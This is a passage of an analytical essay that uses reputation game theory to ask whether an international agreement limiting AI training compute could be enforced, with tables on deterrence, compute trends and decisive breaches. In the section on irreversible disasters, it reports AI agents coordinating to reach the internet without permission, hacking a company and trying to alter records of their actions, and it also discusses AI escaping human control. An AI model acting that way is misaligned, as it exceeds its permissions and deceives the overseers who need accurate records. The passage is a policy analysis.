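| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 22 | 44 |

No number is large enough if the temptation is 1 or more.

An enforcer that faces few possible challenges can compensate with heavier penalties. If the initial belief is 0.1 and only one challenge is possible, the penalty must harm the violator more than ten times as much as the breach benefits it. With two possible challenges, the multiple falls to a little over three, and with four, to a little under two. A weak state might well face penalties ten times its gain, but it is hard to think of a penalty short of war that would be that large relative to the gain for a state that expected superintelligence to make it the dominant power.

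### Counting opportunities

These sums are discouraging if each state can break the agreement only once. But in the model, one rival with many chances can count the same as many rivals with one chance each. Kreps and Wilson call the number of times the store has left to demonstrate its toughness "decisive". So an enforcer that faces only China, or only the United States, might still have many rounds ahead of it.

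How many times states could break the agreement depends on what counts as a separate opportunity. In the game, each entrant makes a new decision after seeing what happened to the last one, and gains from entering even if no one else ever does. A breach of an AI agreement should count as separate only if it meets both conditions.

The draft by Scher and colleagues imposes many duties that a state could neglect. Each party must submit a register of its larger clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before moving chips, submit to continuous monitoring, get the council's consent before selling chip-making equipment, and stop banned research on its territory. The register alone requires about forty filings from each party in ten years.

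Most of these wouldn't pass the tests. A government that hides a cluster and files forty false registers to cover it has made one decision and stuck to it. If other states find out in the sixth year, they will see one breach and respond once. A false register also has no value apart from the training run it conceals. By contrast, a state that was caught and punished would face a new opportunity when it had to decide whether to try again. So would a state that openly ran one model above the limit, saw how others reacted, and considered a larger one.

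An enforcer could try to create more rounds by dividing a large breach into smaller ones. Kreps and Wilson show that if the players meet more often for proportionately smaller stakes, the number of final rounds in which deterrence is doubtful stays the same, so those rounds make up a smaller share of the total. Suppose a rival's whole programme is a single breach with a stake of 100. With the numbers above, the rival faces a 10 per cent chance of punishment and goes ahead. If inspectors could divide the programme into ten steps, each with a tenth of the gain and its own penalty, deterrence would hold for the first seven, or 70 per cent of the stake. With a hundred steps, it would hold for the first 97.

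This is a good argument for reporting duties and staged approvals, which people usually defend as ways of catching cheats. It has two weaknesses. First, most of the gain from building a powerful AI probably comes at the last steps, and a state in a hurry could skip the early ones by openly breaking the agreement. Second, a weak enforcer in the model dislikes imposing any penalty, large or small, while a real government might be willing to refuse an export licence but not to start a trade war. Ten small penalties would then be poor evidence that it would impose a large one.

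The equivalence between one rival and many also fails when the enforcer is unsure of the rival's preferences. Kreps and Wilson consider an entrant that might gain from entering even if it is certain to be fought. A rival with many chances to breach then has a reason to pretend to be that kind, by breaching and accepting punishment until the enforcer stops punishing it. A state with a single chance has little to gain from pretending, so it mostly acts on its real preferences.

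The effect can be large. Suppose the game has very many small rounds, an ordinary rival's temptation is 0.5, the initial belief is 0.1, and the enforcer gains 1.5 times as much from deterring one breach as it loses by punishing one. An enforcer that was sure its rival was ordinary would deter it until almost the end of the game. If the enforcer sees a 10 per cent chance that the rival would breach whatever the punishment, the probability that the rival backs down at the start is only 54 per cent. Otherwise, the two enter a war of attrition from which the enforcer expects no net gain. If that chance is above about 22 per cent, the rival is certain to breach at the start, and the enforcer expects to gain nothing from its reputation. Washington and Beijing surely each have at least that much doubt about how badly the other wants superintelligence.

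### Why the number may grow

Four developments could increase the number of states able to break the agreement. Most of the analysis of these comes from MIRI, which wants an agreement soon and so has a reason to stress how quickly the chance for one could pass. The data on chips come mainly from Epoch AI, a separate organisation.

Better training methods matter most. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). (Barnett is also a co-author of the draft agreement.) At the low rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. At the high rate, that would happen in about fourteen months. After little more than two years at the high rate, the model would need only 10²² FLOP, which someone could do in a week on sixteen H100s without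 anybody's permission, and its cost would have fallen from about $100 million to about $10,000.

These rates apply to a world in which thousands of researchers compete and publish. The draft would restrict that research, which might slow progress a lot. But the restriction would have to hold almost everywhere, and progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Barnett classes continued progress of this sort as almost impossible to reverse, because people can't be made to forget a method.

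According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Because training methods are also improving threefold a year, the world's chips could train about ten times as many models of a given capability each year as the year before. The American share of this capacity is rising, but the total is growing so fast that other countries can still have more chips each year.

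Smuggling spreads AI chips further. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the computing power in the country. One likely route runs through Malaysia. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The 1,000 chips needed for a forbidden run would be less than 0.2% of the median estimate. However, China was evading controls that it did not accept, and smuggling might be harder if Chinese and American customs officers were both looking for the chips.

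States that can use published models have little need to train their own. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest published models take up about a terabyte and fit on a cheap hard drive. No government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. If a company published a model that was dangerous in itself, every state with a few chips could break any rule against using it.

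It may also become harder to tell which state committed a breach. MIRI worries that parties to the agreement could move forbidden research to countries outside it, and that a few leading researchers could give such a country AI capabilities out of proportion to its size. Something similar may already be happening with chips. Heffernan mentions accusations that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a model partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

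However, chips wear out and go out of date within a few years, so a state cut off from new ones would gradually lose its stock. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies joined, no outsider could realistically make modern AI chips for itself. That seems right for the hardware, but better training methods could outweigh the loss of chips. If an outsider lost half its chips every two years while training methods improved threefold a year, after four years it would have a quarter of its chips but need only about an eightieth of the computation to train the same model. Export controls can therefore reduce the number of states able to break the agreement only if the limits on research also hold.

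### Would an early reputation carry over?

If states have few opportunities to violate the agreement now but will have many later, an enforcer might hope to build a reputation in the first few cases and rely on it in the later ones. Suppose first that everyone expects this increase. In the model, the later opportunities then affect decisions today. A weak enforcer that expected thirty more challenges would be certain to punish the first one. Knowing this, the first state able to cheat would comply, even if no other state could cheat yet.

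This works only if the enforcer cares enough about distant cases. Suppose that there will be ten opportunities a year to break the agreement, starting ten years from now. If the enforcer discounts future benefits by 10 per cent a year, deterring all of these breaches would be worth about 35 times as much as deterring one today. That would easily justify a punishment now, even one that did the enforcer considerable harm. But a reputation can lapse when a government changes. If the chance of a lapse is one in four each year, roughly what a four-year term implies, the value falls to about 0.6 of one deterred breach today. Punishing is then no longer worthwhile if deterring a breach benefits the enforcer 1.5 times as much as punishing one harms it.

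The outcome is worse if the number of states able to break the agreement grows unexpectedly. If states expect only two challenges in all and the first violator goes ahead, then with an initial belief of 0.1 and a temptation of 0.5, the enforcer has an 80 per cent chance of letting the violation pass and revealing that it is weak. If it does, and thirty more states then turn out to be able to break the agreement, none has any reason to hold back. If the enforcer had never been tested, those thirty would have started with a belief of 0.1, and nearly all would have complied.

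Once many possible violations lay ahead, even a small suspicion that the enforcer was tough would be enough to deter them, so a good early record would add little, though a bad one could ruin deterrence. An enforcer that privately expects cheap training to spread therefore has a reason to say so, and to publish its evidence, before the first breach.

In the chain-store game, the store can fight in every town, one after another, at the same cost each time. An enforcer facing many violators at once may not be able to punish them all. If thirty states broke the rules in the same year and the enforcer could punish only five, each would face about a 17 per cent risk of punishment, even if nobody doubted the enforcer's resolve. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few states that refused to comply, but that enough untracked hardware in such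 states could make the whole system unworkable.

The later breaches would also be harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and they expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The million-dollar run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use a data centre of about the size at which detection becomes doubtful.

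Progress could eventually make the rule unenforceable. A reader commenting on MIRI's post about the thresholds thinks 10²⁰ FLOP, or 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough to build superintelligence. The reader argues that no one could police that, so no plan should depend on doing so. The figure is a guess, and far below anything that current methods suggest. But if governments came to believe that limits on computation would stop working by a particular date, the enforcer would have no opportunities to show its toughness after that date, and possible violators shortly before it would have the least to fear. With an initial belief of 0.1, deterrence would become unreliable for the last three opportunities if the temptation were 0.5, and for the last twenty-one if it were 0.9.

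## When one violation could settle the matter

In every example so far, the enforcer could let a breach pass and still try to deter the next possible violator. A decisive violation, which no later punishment could undo, might remove that chance. People who fear such a breach have in mind AI that speeds up AI research, a lasting military lead, or a loss of control that harms everyone. Faster research would matter mainly because it would bring the military lead or the loss of control sooner.

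### AI that does AI research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent review of the evidence. The group includes scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and universities. They define an intelligence explosion as AI accelerating its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. Once AI systems can do research as well as human experts, a developer can run many of them at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. These systems would design better successors, which would in turn be better researchers.

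But discoveries get harder as a field uses up its easy ones. Economists express the balance between a growing research workforce and this growing difficulty as a number, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, put it between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If it stayed in that range after AI research was fully automated, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

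Other constraints could well prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers need chips for experiments, and the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody has enough data to say whether they must. A frontier training run can take three months or more, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, but this is the company's own measurement.

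These estimates describe a leading company that can use all its chips openly. A state cheating in secret would have fewer chips for experiments, so a lack of computation would probably slow it more. But Barnett points out that a model able to automate AI research could improve training methods just by running, which takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Limits on what human researchers may study would then achieve much less. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before any such model exists, but their agreement lets people keep using the models already built, which was less risky in 2025 than it is now.

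### A lead that lasts

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could, for example, wreck a rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", the state could prevent nuclear retaliation. AI might make this possible by finding the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or by making missile defence work. Only a strategic monopoly would be fully decisive, because otherwise the rival could still punish the violator.

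*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view of Leopold Aschenbrenner, an advocate of racing, that if AI progress suddenly accelerated, a lead of "mere months" might be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that because armed forces adapt slowly, much faster science could find ways around a deterrent sooner than its owner could repair it. It gives the example of the first Columbia-class missile submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031.

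A strategic monopoly is harder to get than this suggests. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains that the leading state would have to cut the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires several difficult technical conditions to be met at once. Finding nine-tenths of a rival's submarines would not be enough if the rest could still destroy the leader's cities.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step in AI capability would be decisive. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking.) Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country using today's models but not one whose AI was only slightly behind. They think staying far enough ahead would be difficult, since rivals can train on the leader's outputs, steal its models or sabotage its data centres.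 AI companies generally rank at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means they can keep out the best-resourced states.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write about a race. Under a working agreement, other states would have stopped advancing, so a secret violator would gain on them every month until they noticed. But the complying superpower would still have huge numbers of chips, and could restart its own programme or steal the violator's model. A lasting lead therefore seems to require both a long delay before discovery and a rapid speed-up in research. That combination is possible, but nobody has shown it is likely.

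### A disaster that nobody can reverse

A breach could be decisive without benefiting the violator if it led to an AI system escaping human control. Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement to prevent such a loss of control, which they think current training methods make likely. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control is the likely result of letting AI improve itself at full speed, and warn that people may get only one chance to prevent it.

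The clearest recent warning came in July 2026 from roughly 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had given separate cybersecurity tests. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. This shows that present systems can evade their operators, but it is much weaker evidence that future ones could evade everybody for good. Chan and colleagues also mention some reasons for hope, including that AI might surpass people in a few narrow fields long before it does so in general, and that it might speed up safety research.

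Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic. These judgements concern systems that nobody has built, and no experiment can yet settle them.

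### Why certain punishment may not deter

Suppose a government considering a breach knows that the enforcer will punish it, but not whether the punishment will come in time. Let q be the probability that the breach succeeds before punishment takes effect, V the value of success to the government, and L the government's loss if it fails and is punished. The expected gain from a breach exceeds the expected loss when qV > (1 − q)L, or equivalently when q > L ÷ (V + L).

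| Value of success (V) | Break-even q if L = 20 | Break-even q if L = 100 | Break-even q if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 83% | 98% |
| 100 | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 9% | 50% |

If punishment means a loss of 20 and success is worth 100, a breach is worth trying when its chance of success is above one in five. If success is worth 1,000, a one-in-forty chance is enough. The violator doesn't need to be sure that success would be worth that much. A government that sees a 10 per cent chance that success would be worth 1,000, and otherwise expects it to be worth 10, should value success at 109.

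q depends on how quickly others notice and act. Suppose a project takes three months and inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding it in any month. If they could stop it the moment they found it, it would succeed 34 per cent of the time. If stopping it took another month, only discoveries in the first two months would help, and q would be 49 per cent. Sanctions that needed three months to hurt would never stop it, even if they were certain to be imposed.

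A reputation for punishing does not lower q. It deters only by making the violator expect the enforcer to act when there is time. If V is 100, L is 20 and q is 5 per cent, the government will comply only if it thinks an enforcer with time to act would do so with a probability above 88 per cent. In the chain-store model, with an initial belief of 0.1, deterring it would take at least 18 possible challenges. If V is 1,000 and q is 1 per cent, the probability has to exceed 99 per cent, which would take 237 challenges. Even these figures are too favourable to the enforcer, because they are based on a game that continues after a breach succeeds. If V is 1,000 and q is 5 per cent, no reputation is enough. A strong reputation might even raise q by giving violators more reason to hide.

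### When fear of disaster restrains a violator

The violator may also lose control of what it builds. Suppose a government values keeping control at 100 and losing control at −1,000, and thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Building the system uses resources worth 10. The project's expected value is then 50 − 500 − 10 = −460, so the government should comply even if nobody threatens it.

This changes if the state expects a rival to build the system anyway. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two states in which a catastrophe hurts both, whoever causes it. With the numbers above, and equal chances of control, waiting for the rival is worth −500. Going first is worth −460, because it carries the same risk of disaster plus some chance of the prize. Since the expected harm from disaster is the same either way, a worse disaster does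 not slow the race. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which waiting is safe and striking first risks retaliation.

Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that the rival is already racing. An agreement is meant to stop the rival from racing. In this example, the government prefers to comply unless it is more than 92 per cent sure that its rival will cheat. Overconfidence lowers that threshold quickly. It falls to 70 per cent if the government thinks it would have a 60 per cent chance of keeping control and its rival only 50. Tan calls this extra incentive to go first the "saviour premium". Fear of disaster therefore helps sustain an agreement while each side trusts the other, but can hasten its collapse once that trust is gone.

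Leaders might also accept the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. An enforcer can influence both V and L. In Tan's equations, as the share of the gains promised to the loser approaches half, no prize is large enough to make going first worthwhile.

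### Before and after completion

A weak store fights in an early town to deter entry in later ones. After a completed decisive breach, an enforcer may have no later violations to deter. A violator with lasting military supremacy could withstand punishment and decide for itself what other states were allowed to build. If the breach had caused a global catastrophe, no one would be left to deter, or no one left would be able to commit another violation. In either case, punishing would harm the enforcer and bring it no benefit, however patient it was. The enforcer would be in the same position as the store in its last town, and a violator can work that out in advance.

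A state might also build a very powerful system without being able to dominate the others. A third state might then consider copying it, and a reputation for punishing violators would still have some use. But the third state would have seen that the project was feasible and that the first violator kept its system, so punishment after the fact would have to be very severe to deter it.

Before a violating project is complete, the enforcer has a direct reason to act. Suppose it would lose 1,000 from a decisive breach and 20 from intervening, and that intervention stops the project half the time. Intervening is then worthwhile if the project has more than a 4 per cent chance of proving decisive, even if no other state ever hears of it. In the model's terms, this enforcer is tough even if it has no unusual taste for conflict. Other governments can make the same estimate, so they may believe the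 threat even if the enforcer has never punished a violation.

In *Rational Appeasement* (2004), Treisman argues that a state facing many challengers should often give in to some to save its strength for others, but grants that giving in is never rational when the challenger would destroy the state in a single round. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise expect states to disable a rival's project before it is finished.

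A state with a high direct stake may still not act, because it could also lose a lot by acting. If intervening risked a war and so carried a loss of 500 instead of 20, then on the same assumptions it would be worthwhile only if the project were certain to prove decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. American leaders may have judged correctly that they could tolerate a Chinese bomb, but a leader could easily make the same judgment about an ambiguous AI project and be wrong.

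### Would worried leaders follow through?

Barnett wrote in August 2026 that leaders might be unwilling to commit to the extreme measures that enforcement could require, such as military force, and that deterrence would then be too weak. But Barnett also wrote that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the agreement against others.

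The second remark amounts to a claim about the initial belief, δ. If only worried governments would sign such an agreement, signing would be good evidence of toughness. The strength of that evidence depends on how many unworried governments would sign too. Suppose other states initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that a government is worried enough to enforce the agreement, and that 90 per cent of worried governments would sign. If 30 per cent of unworried governments would also sign, a signature raises the estimate to 25 per cent. If only 10 per cent of them would, it rises to 50 per cent.

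Governments that aren't worried about AI could still have reasons to sign. Scher and colleagues propose attracting reluctant states with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and pressing others with sanctions. A signature obtained in these ways is poor evidence that a government fears AI. It is much stronger evidence when a country at the front of AI development gives up its lead, because that is a large sacrifice. Barnett's argument is therefore most convincing for the United States and China, as long as the leaders who signed remain in office. Even then it shows only that those leaders fear AI, and to act against a violator they would also have to fear AI more than the confrontation.

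### When nobody agrees that a breach is decisive

Governments may be unable to tell whether a breach is decisive. Barnett writes that there are no clear "points of no return", since nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous further development. Chan and colleagues note that much of the evidence that would help, such as how much automation is speeding up research, is available only inside the companies.

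Using the same figures as before (a loss of 1,000, a cost of 20 and an even chance that intervention works), the enforcer's position depends on how likely it thinks the breach is to prove decisive:

| Chance that the breach proves decisive | Expected loss if ignored | Loss avoided by intervening | Net result of intervening | Gain from deterring one similar breach, per unit of net cost (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
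| 0.5% | 5 | 2.5 | −17.5 | 0.3 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| 3% | 30 | 15 | −5 | 6 |
| 4% | 40 | 20 | 0 | no net cost |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | +30 | no net cost |

Above 4 per cent, the enforcer should intervene even if doing so deters no other breach. Between about 1.3 and 4 per cent, it loses by intervening in this one case but comes out ahead if that deters a single similar breach. Exemplary enforcement makes most sense in this range, because the breach is serious enough that deterring the next one is valuable, but it probably won't end the game. Below 1.3 per cent, the enforcer, like the landlord, has to deter several other breaches to come out ahead.

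The range is narrow, and no government could estimate the probability precisely enough to know whether it fell inside. Two competent intelligence agencies' estimates might easily differ by a factor of ten. Reputation can matter because of this uncertainty. Other states wouldn't know how dangerous the enforcer thought such projects were, and they would infer from an expensive response to a doubtful case that it took the danger seriously. They might then hold back from similar projects, whatever they thought of the danger themselves.

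### Advancing by small steps

A violator can also keep each step too small to provoke a response. Suppose a rival approaches a decisive system in twenty steps, each of which adds two percentage points to its chance of getting there. Taken alone, each step is the 2 per cent case in the table. The enforcer would lose 20 by stopping it and avoid a loss of only 10, so it lets the step pass. By the end, the rival has a 40 per cent chance of success and the enforcer's expected loss is 400.

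An enforcer that foresaw all twenty steps would judge the first one differently. If acting at once had a 50% chance of halting the whole programme, the enforcer would give up 20 to avoid an expected loss of 200. But it can always plan to act at the next step instead, and the same reasoning will apply then. Waiting is sensible only if stopping the rival later would be as easy as stopping it now and the enforcer can recognise its last chance. Barnett's point about unseen thresholds suggests it may not recognise that chance, and faster research would make later action harder. At ten times today's pace, progress that now leaves a government a year to react would leave it five weeks. Under the draft agreement, the accused state could take nearly one of those weeks to acknowledge and explain a complaint.

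Treisman notes that giving way can be rational even to a challenger with unlimited long-term aims, if each demand is limited. Delaying the fight may help a state last longer by saving its resources for deterring others. This is poor advice when each concession speeds up the rival's next advance, because the saved resources will be worth less by the time the state needs them.

Small steps suit chain-store reasoning in one respect, because they give the enforcer many rounds against the same rival and no single round settles the matter. By punishing the second step even when doing so hurts its own interests, the enforcer could show that it will treat later steps as parts of one programme. But the rival is stronger at step nineteen than at step two, and punishing it then may hurt the enforcer far more.

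A legal threshold is meant to solve this problem by turning gradual progress into a clear breach, but it is hard to place. If the line is close to the danger, every crossing is worth stopping, but the enforcer has little time and q is high. If the line is far from the danger, the enforcer has time, but a single crossing looks harmless and hardly worth punishing. Many existing models took more than the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the first state to exceed it slightly could truthfully claim that it had endangered nobody. An enforcer that punished that state anyway would do so almost entirely to discourage the next crossing.

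## What punishing a weak state tells a strong one

In the chain-store game, every price war costs the store the same, so a fight in one town is good evidence that the store will fight in the next. The cost of punishing a state for breaking an AI agreement varies much more from one state to another. Suppose that punishing a small state would cost the enforcer 1, a middle power 3, and a superpower 10. Other governments know these costs, but not the highest cost the enforcer would bear to punish a breach, which they think is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12.

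At first they see a 17 per cent chance (2 in 12) that the enforcer's limit is above 10, in which case it would punish the superpower. If the enforcer punishes the small state, they learn only that the enforcer's limit is at least 1, and the chance rises to 18 per cent (2 in 11). If the enforcer punishes the middle power, they learn that its limit is at least 3, and the chance rises to 22 per cent (2 in 9).

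| What the enforcer has done | Chance it would punish the small state | Chance it would punish the middle power | Chance it would punish the superpower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 92% | 75% | 17% |
| Punished the small state | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| Punished the middle power | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Punished the superpower | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Let the small state's breach pass | 0% | 0% | 0% |
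| Let the middle power's breach pass | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Let the superpower's breach pass | 90% | 70% | 0% |

The superpower complies if the chance in the last column is greater than its temptation. Raising that chance from 17 to 22 per cent therefore changes its decision only if the penalty would harm it between 4.5 and 6 times as much as the breach would benefit it.

An enforcer that lets the small state's breach pass ruins its reputation with everyone, while one that lets the superpower's breach pass still looks 90 per cent likely to punish the small state. Treisman similarly argues that when a state gives way because fighting would be very damaging, observers learn little about what it will do when fighting would do it little harm. He finds Margaret Thatcher's worry that losing the Falklands would invite challenges in Gibraltar and Belize fairly reasonable, because the stakes were alike.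 He is less persuaded by Ronald Reagan's claim that American credibility would collapse worldwide unless the Sandinistas lost in Nicaragua.

### When an example teaches more

When observers see a punishment, they update their estimate of the chance that the enforcer would punish the superpower by dividing it by the probability they had given to the punishment they saw. They already thought the enforcer 75 per cent likely to punish the middle power, so seeing it do so multiplies their estimate by only 1.33. A less expected punishment raises the estimate by a larger factor. Suppose observers had thought there was an even chance that the enforcer would punish nobody, and otherwise held the beliefs described above. Their estimate for the superpower would start at 8 per cent, and seeing the small state punished would more than double it, but only to the same 18 per cent. So an enforcer with a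 poor record can repair it by punishing a small state, but this does not deter a superpower.

The result depends on observers thinking that limits are evenly spread. If they thought half of governments had a limit of 2 and the other half a limit of 12, punishing the middle power would raise their estimate of the chance that the superpower would be punished from 50 to 100 per cent. The chain-store game is all-or-nothing in this way, since a tough store fights everyone. That seems a poor description of governments, which often accept small losses and refuse large ones.

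The figures also rest on the assumption that every breach is equally dangerous. If the superpower's breach were three times as dangerous as the others, the enforcer might accept three times the burden to punish it. Observers would then put the chance of the enforcer punishing the superpower at 72 per cent before it punished the small state and 79 per cent afterwards. Almost all of the deterrence would therefore come from the danger of the superpower's breach.

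Bluffing weakens the evidence further. An enforcer with a limit of 0.5 loses a little by punishing the small state, but might do so to impress the middle power. If every such enforcer bluffed, other states would learn nothing from seeing the small state punished, and the estimate for the superpower would stay at 17 per cent. If half of the enforcers with limits below 3 bluffed against the middle power, punishing it would raise the estimate to 19 per cent instead of 22.

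### What governments infer from past conduct

Scholars disagree about whether leaders reason in this way. Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) starts from the finding in social psychology that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. A government dislikes seeing a rival stand firm, so it concludes that the rival is resolute. When the rival backs down, the government thinks the situation forced it to. If this is right, Beijing would think Washington somewhat more resolute for punishing a small state but would not think it weak for holding back, so sparing a violator would do less damage than the table implies. American allies would do the opposite, attributing a punishment to circumstances and a failure to punish to character.

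Daryl Press went further in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He argued that leaders judge a threat by the threatening state's current power and the interests it has at stake, and pay little attention to its past behavior. He found that in the crises of 1938 and 1939, German leaders weighed British and French threats mainly by the military balance, not by the two countries' earlier retreats. If he is right, the rows of the table would hardly differ, because observers would work out the enforcer's limit from scratch each time.

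Others, including Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in their statistical work, find that past conduct does count. In War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?*, the two argue that it matters more for whether a crisis begins than for who wins it. Before a crisis, leaders who want to hide their plans have to judge a possible opponent from indirect signs, including how it behaved elsewhere. This stage matters most to an enforcer, which mostly wants to prevent breaches from starting. NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, argues similarly about nuclear guarantees that because nobody can know beforehand whether Washington would risk Los Angeles to defend Berlin, its past behaviour strongly affects how much risk a challenger thinks Washington would accept.

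Both sides cite Saddam Hussein. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo report that American conduct in earlier conflicts, including Kosovo in 1999, strengthened his belief that the United States would not risk urban warfare and high casualties to remove him. Chamberlain, the political scientist who wrote *Cheap Threats*, replied in War on the Rocks that Saddam believed America would act against him and chose to resist anyway. The two claims are compatible if he expected bombing but not a march on Baghdad. Like the observers in the table, he would then have taken a series of punishments that risked little for the punisher as evidence of a limit on what it would risk.

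A state's past conduct probably matters most when its current power and interests leave doubt about what it will do. This makes it harder to deter a superpower by punishing a small state. Everyone already expects the United States to be able to punish a small state, so doing it gives others little new information. Whether it would punish China is much less certain, but a fight with a small state is weak evidence on that question.

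### When the target has a reputation too

Punishing the superpower would prove that the enforcer was willing to punish anyone. But the small state already thought the enforcer was 92 per cent likely to punish it, and the middle power thought 75 per cent, which is enough to deter both if their temptation was 0.5. Only the superpower would learn something important. It may have more opportunities to break the agreement, and it also has a reputation to protect.

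Kreps and Wilson's second model describes this setting as a war of attrition in which each side is unsure whether the other is tough. A tough rival gains from a breach even if it is punished, while an ordinary one can only pretend to be tough and hope that the enforcer gives up first.

In each round of fighting, a weak enforcer loses 1 and an ordinary rival loses 1 − b, where b is the temptation. Whichever gives in first shows that it was pretending and loses all the remaining rounds. If the rival knew that a weak enforcer would give in next month, it would hold out until then, and the enforcer would do the same if it could predict the rival. So each gives in at random, just often enough that the other gains nothing on average by holding out a little longer.

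Kreps and Wilson calculate these rates for a game with very many small rounds. Let t be the time remaining, and a the enforcer's gain from deterring one breach, divided by its loss from carrying out one punishment. A rival that outlasts the enforcer gains bt and loses 1 − b per unit of time while holding out, so the enforcer must give in at a rate of (1 − b)/(bt). An enforcer that outlasts the rival gains at and loses 1 per unit of time while holding out, so the rival must give in at a rate of 1/(at). Each side appears more likely to be tough the longer the fight goes on, and any side that was pretending has given in by some date before the game ends.

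A side may give in immediately if its initial reputation is too weak relative to the other's. The threshold is δ raised to the power b ÷ [a(1 − b)], where δ is the initial belief that the enforcer is tough. If the enforcer thinks the probability that the rival is tough is below this threshold, the rival may back down at the start, and if it is above, the enforcer may.

Suppose that deterring one breach is worth 15 to the enforcer in the three-state example. Then a is 15 against the small state, 5 against the middle power and 1.5 against the superpower. If δ is 0.1, the balance points are:

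| Temptation | Small state (a = 15) | Middle power (a = 5) | Superpower (a = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 63% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 54% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 1.6% | 0.0001% |

With a temptation of 0.5, the enforcer has the advantage over the small state unless it is at least 86 per cent sure that the state is tough, meaning that it would breach whatever the punishment. Against the superpower, the enforcer loses the advantage at 22 per cent. If it thought the superpower had a 50 per cent chance of being tough, it would give in at the first challenge with a probability of 72 per cent. With a temptation of 0.8 or more, almost any chance that the superpower is tough puts the enforcer at a disadvantage.

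The contests can be long. With a temptation of 0.5 against the superpower, and beliefs at the balance point, there is a 32 per cent chance that both sides are still fighting halfway through the agreement's life. The median fight lasts about a third of the agreement's life, or more than three years if ten years remain. The enforcer gives in first three times out of five. Relative to what each side loses per round, the rival has less to win by holding out than the enforcer does, so it will keep fighting only if it has a better chance that its opponent will give in.

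The model leaves out other options governments have, such as negotiating a pause or trading concessions on other matters. It also treats the agreement as the only issue, while China or the United States would worry about how backing down over a training run would affect its other disputes. This would make each of them more willing to accept punishment than the value of the training run alone would suggest.

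### Why weak states resist as well

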